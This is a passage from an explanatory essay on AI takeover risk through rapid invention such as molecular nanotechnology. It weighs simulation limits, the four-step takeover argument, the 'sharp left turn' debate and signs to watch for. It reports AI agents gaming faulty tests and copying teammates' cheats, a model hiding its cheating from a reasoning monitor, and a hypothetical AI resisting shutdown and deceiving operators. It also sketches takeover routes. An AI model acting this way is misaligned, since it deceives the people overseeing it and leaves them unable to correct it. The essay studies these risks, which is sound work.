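A physicist who writes as titotal disagrees, in essays such as *Bandgaps, brains, and bioweapons* and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (both 2023). The equations of quantum mechanics are known but almost impossible to solve exactly. On a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, describing one electron takes a thousand numbers, and describing ten takes 10^30. Chemists therefore use approximations, which can be badly wrong. The most common ones put the energy gap that makes silicon a semiconductor at roughly half its measured value. If even a very clever AI must rely on approximations, it has to keep running experiments, and experiments on single atoms are slow. titotal also points to the Nottingham project, which set out to test the diamond proposals but never reached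 the stage of building with diamond.

Biology shows that self-copying molecular factories are possible, and Arnold's enzyme shows that evolution left useful chemistry unexplored. But living things such as grass are not evidence for the particular machines in *Nanosystems*, which would work in a vacuum and have no biological counterpart. Biology also gives no indication of how long those machines would take to develop.

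The 2026 results give titotal some support on simulation. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond between the carbon and the tool was slightly stronger than the new carbon-silicon bond, by 0.06 eV. That suggests the carbon should usually have stayed on the tool, but it stayed on the surface more than nine times out of ten. A fuller simulation of the whole pull did show the carbon staying on the surface, but the team published it along with the experiment, so it wasn't a real prediction. One wrong product also kept appearing when they tried to make the second chain, and they have two explanations for it but can't yet choose between them.

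When the margin was larger, though, the calculations worked well. The redesigned tool raised the difference between the two bonds from 0.03 eV to 0.3 eV, and every time it behaved as the team had hoped. The hydrogen reaction, with a margin of about 2 eV, nearly always succeeded, 34 years after Musgrave and his colleagues had calculated it for diamond. An inventor can work with inaccurate predictions by looking for designs in which the likely errors don't matter, as Drexler did when he asked for a margin of 0.9 eV. titotal is right that the approximations are poor, but being able to design around the errors weakens the conclusion that an AI would have to test nearly everything.

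Those 34 years are also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The calculation was good, but people had no way to make clean probes, stand the molecules upright and see what had happened. A faster thinker might have thought of the inverted microscope sooner, since the idea seems to have required no new physics. But somebody would still have had to make the molecules, cool the equipment and find out which parts failed.

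Suppose a project needs a thousand experiments, one after another, each taking a day to plan and a day to run. People would take 2,000 days. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster would still take just over 1,000 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments to run. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only a tenth as many, it would finish in about 100 days. Choosing experiments well therefore matters far more than thinking fast, and CBN's tool is a hint that this advantage is real, because one well-chosen change replaced what could have been a long search.

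Nobody knows whether the work would take a thousand experiments or a million. CBN has shown how to add or remove a few kinds of atom on one kind of surface, but a working assembler would need many more reactions, moving parts, a way to reload its tools and far better error correction. An AI could buy more microscopes, but it would still have to run the steps that depend on earlier results one after another. It would probably prefer proteins, at least at first, because it could test thousands of guesses in parallel and the guesses are already good.

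## What does this mean for catastrophic risk from AI?

An AI that could test thousands of guesses in parallel might develop a powerful new technology before people understood what it was doing. Humans dominate other animals largely through technologies that no other animal can make, and some writers expect a much more capable AI to gain a similar advantage over humans. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the first AI with machines like Drexler's could defeat every rival, human or artificial, even if its lead were only a few months.

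### Four steps to a takeover

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI can invent a technology that would give it decisive power.
2. It can make that technology in useful quantities.
3. It does both before anyone reacts.
4. It wants to use the technology against people.

Evidence about invention is mainly relevant to the first two steps. AI systems have found proofs and designs that no human planned, mostly where a computer could check the answer. They have done much less to turn new designs into working machines. To attempt that, an AI would need access to someone else's laboratory.

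The third step depends partly on how long the experiments take and partly on how fast the product spreads. A lead isn't always decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not take over the world. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind machines that copy themselves, which bombs can't do. Going from one gram of such machines to a million tonnes takes forty doublings. Algae can double in less than a day, and at about one doubling a day the process would take about forty days. Drexler's designs would double every hour and take less than two days. If each doubling took a year, as it might for ordinary factories, people would have forty years to respond.

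The fourth step needs separate evidence about how AI systems behave, because we can learn almost nothing from an AI's skill at designing motors about what it would do with one.

### Does it have to be nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their argument doesn't depend on their guess that an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology quickly. The takeover story in their book leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom.

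Having more than one route to takeover raises the risk. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each of the four steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The chance of all four is then about 6%. If the AI could try any of ten technologies, each with an independent 12.5% chance of passing the first three steps, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 74%, and the overall risk is about 37%. Real technologies are less independent, since slow experiments would delay many of them at once. However many routes there are, the risk can't exceed the chance that the AI wants to take over, so the fourth step is the most important.

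An AI might not have to invent anything to do great harm. If it could break into computers, earn money, and persuade or pay people to help it, existing technology would give it many ways to do so. Taking over permanently is harder, because people run the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on. It would have to keep their cooperation or replace them with robots, and building that many robots would be slow and hard to hide. A new technology would matter mostly because it could quickly make the AI independent of people.

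### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes how the first and fourth steps could happen together. He expects some team eventually to train an AI whose abilities carry over so well to unfamiliar problems that it masters physics or bioengineering, perhaps without special training in either. He cites humans as a precedent, since they reached the Moon without first being bred for skill at rocket engineering. He calls this jump in ability a "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's good behavior to fail at the same time.

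He imagines a company that trains its AI in video games. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game and, in Minecraft, leaves the landscape intact. The company concludes that AI is easy to control. Then the AI becomes far more capable, realizes that it can't achieve much if it is switched off, and starts to resist and deceive its operators.

Soares thinks abilities carry over better than good behavior because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. If an AI misjudges the strength of a bridge, the bridge will collapse, whether it was built for people or for the AI itself. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals toward what people want. Similarly, evolution used hunger and sexual desire to get people to leave more offspring. Those desires stayed when people learned enough to invent contraception, but they no longer led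 so reliably to children.

A commenter on Soares's post asks why skill at science should arrive together with determined pursuit of goals. The commenter points out that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness a lot of energy did not let people create a lot of matter. The question is fair, and Soares doesn't settle it in the post, which he says is a summary of his position rather than a full argument for it.

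### Was the human leap a special case?

Pope replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Before culture, animals passed on their genes but almost nothing they had learned. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. So if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would grow about 100,000 times as fast as genes could change.

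On this account, a huge amount of learning was lost until culture began to preserve it. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than training billions of small learners and deleting them, so Pope doesn't think an AI could make a comparable gain by saving wasted learning. He considers evolution a poor guide to AI risk because AI training doesn't share this flaw.

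Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own laboratory data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks researchers can study the dangers on present systems. He lists eight methods for making AI behave well and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the 88 pairings to clash disastrously. This is somewhat reassuring, but the advances were mostly ways to train similar models more efficiently, so they are weak evidence about an AI that can suddenly do things its trainers never imagined.

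Pope's historical account is also disputed. Jan Kulveit calls part of it misleading in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, and *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* cites his point that researchers disagree about whether the decisive change was language, accurate imitation or new social structures. Until they agree, it is hard to be sure that AI won't undergo a similar change. One possible counterpart to the waste Pope describes is that an LLM can work something out during a conversation without changing its permanent knowledge, so the lesson can be lost when the conversation ends. Nobody has shown that this waste is anywhere near as large.

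### A designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he objects that Pope explains only how people pass ideas on. He argues that people also judge ideas and keep building on the good ones, and that this was not a one-off event, because it still leads them to new ideas.

He offers a different comparison, in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to leave as many descendants as possible. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food, checks that these work in Africa, and goes away. When she comes back in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. Humans haven't died out, so her design hasn't failed completely, but she could hardly have predicted what they would do once they could invent things. Programmers who left an AI to invent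 new technology on its own would be in much the same position.

People can watch an AI more closely than Ev watched humans, so much of the risk depends on how closely they do. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how far a system can go before anyone corrects it. OpenAI's agents had a good deal of slack when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, because people redirected them very little. But they also had a narrow task and a proof checker at the end, and an AI developing a new industry would have neither.

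Optimists such as Pope and Beren Millidge argue that good behavior may carry over *further* than ability, because it is easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes says, for example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI could learn that people object to a weapon long before it could build one. This is a good argument that an AI will know what people want, but Soares worries that it will know this and not care.

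### Results nobody chose, and plans nobody can trust

An AI that invented by open-ended search would be dangerous in a different way from one that invented by planning. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue, all of which can differ. Developers using ordinary training at least try to reward the result they want, whereas those running an open-ended search set up conditions that they hope will lead to it, which makes their role more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

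Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only thirty generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great damage without reducing the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable a search is by copying it partway through, running the copies separately and seeing how far they diverge. They expect many of the earlier accidents to come from the reality gap, the difference between a simulation and the real world.

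They also draw a more hopeful lesson from evolution than Soares does. Love, justice and curiosity go well beyond what reproduction requires, and they argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from humans breaking away from evolution's incentives. An evolved AI might also develop better values than the ones its designers rewarded. But humans are judging the process that produced their own values. With AI, people would be in evolution's position, and the AI's new values might not include any concern for them.

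Hughes and colleagues point out that open-ended systems become less predictable by design, so people must be able to direct them, and the systems must draw people's attention to unexpected results that might matter. Because their definition requires learnable products, they think people must understand those products for the system to be useful as well as safe. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that people will accept results they don't understand if a checker approves them. This is fairly harmless in mathematics but riskier with a molecular machine, because a test might show that the machine does its job without showing what else it does.

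One advantage of a planning system is that people can ask for its plan before it builds anything. The chemists at CBN could explain their redesigned tool, and others can check their bond energies. An AI could give the same kind of explanation, but it might be false. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues. In that experiment, a monitor could catch an AI cheating by reading its written reasoning. But when the researchers also rewarded the AI for satisfying the monitor and trained it heavily, it kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

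Outsiders can check some plans without trusting the planner, by repeating its calculations or looking at which chemicals it orders. This gets harder as plans get longer and as the planner comes to know more than the people checking its work.

### Cheating that spreads

Even an AI that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

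Cheating spread even when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. When the networks moved to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

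The 94% figure comes from a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw accepted cheats in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so this behavior is not inevitable. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. Some agents may have just copied the one method that worked, and cheating on a test is very different from seizing power. Still, the results show that testing AI systems one at a time can miss a serious problem. Groups of agents that share their work already matter for invention, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

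### Would the rest of the world slow it down?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species.

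Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. If this gap is real, the year's mathematical proofs are weak evidence of how soon AI could found a new field of engineering.

The best reply is that many of these constraints affect only those who accept them. A drug company waits for clinical trials because the law requires them and because it doesn't want to harm patients. An AI that meant harm, or a person using one to cause harm, would skip the trials and would not need to persuade hospitals to adopt anything. If one reckless actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, slow adoption by most organizations offers no protection.

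Physical limits are different, because an AI would have to wait as long as a person for the same experiment to finish. The slow progress of single-atom chemistry is therefore better evidence against a sudden takeover than the slow progress of hospitals. This reassurance covers only technologies that need such experiments, and it lasts only until somebody finds a faster test.

Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that society should become more resilient instead of relying on well-behaved models. They expect highly capable AI to be widely available, so they want defenses that still work when somebody misuses it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also limits the claim, saying that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving themselves. Soares's sharp left turn would also be a discontinuity,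 even without self-improvement. The dispute is therefore largely about whether such a jump is likely, and slow adoption in the past can't settle that.

### Signs to watch for

Some developments would make the first three steps of the takeover argument more plausible, and people could observe them before any catastrophe.

| What to watch | State in December 2026 | What would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
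| AI-run laboratories | Lila Sciences tests AI ideas automatically but describes no finished inventions | An AI repeatedly goes from hypothesis to working product without people choosing the experiments or fixing the equipment |
| Simulation in chemistry | CBN's fullest simulation came out along with the experiment it explains | Predictions published in advance keep coming true for unfamiliar molecules, and chemists stop testing most of them |
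| Building with single atoms | About 93% success in placing a carbon pair, with tools that work once | Machines reload their own tools and correct their own errors |
| Self-copying | Living cells do it | An artificial machine makes all its own parts from simple materials |
| Open-ended research | Experts rejected the agents' papers | Experts accept papers in which an AI also chose the question |

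Simulation could remove the delay that protects people most, which is the time physical experiments take. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents computer tests from replacing some drug trials, since removing those barriers could bring treatments to patients sooner. The same progress would let an AI develop a harmful technology with fewer visible experiments. The case for a sudden leap would be weaker if molecules proposed by newer models kept failing in the laboratory about as often as those proposed by older ones.

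For the fourth step, worrying signs would be agents hiding their cheating more often as they became more capable, or their stated plans no longer matching what they did. An encouraging sign would be agents keeping to the rules after a large jump in ability, in situations that nobody had trained them for. Soares isn't reassured by a model that answers moral questions well. He says that passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but his view is hard to test because he can't say in advance which thresholds, and he thinks most of the warning evidence people will get has already appeared.

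A more direct test would give groups of AI agents real laboratory work and a chance to break a safety rule unnoticed, and would be repeated with each new model. Outsiders would learn from it only if the AI companies published the results, and a company whose AI had learned to go from hypothesis to product by itself would have a strong commercial reason to withhold them.
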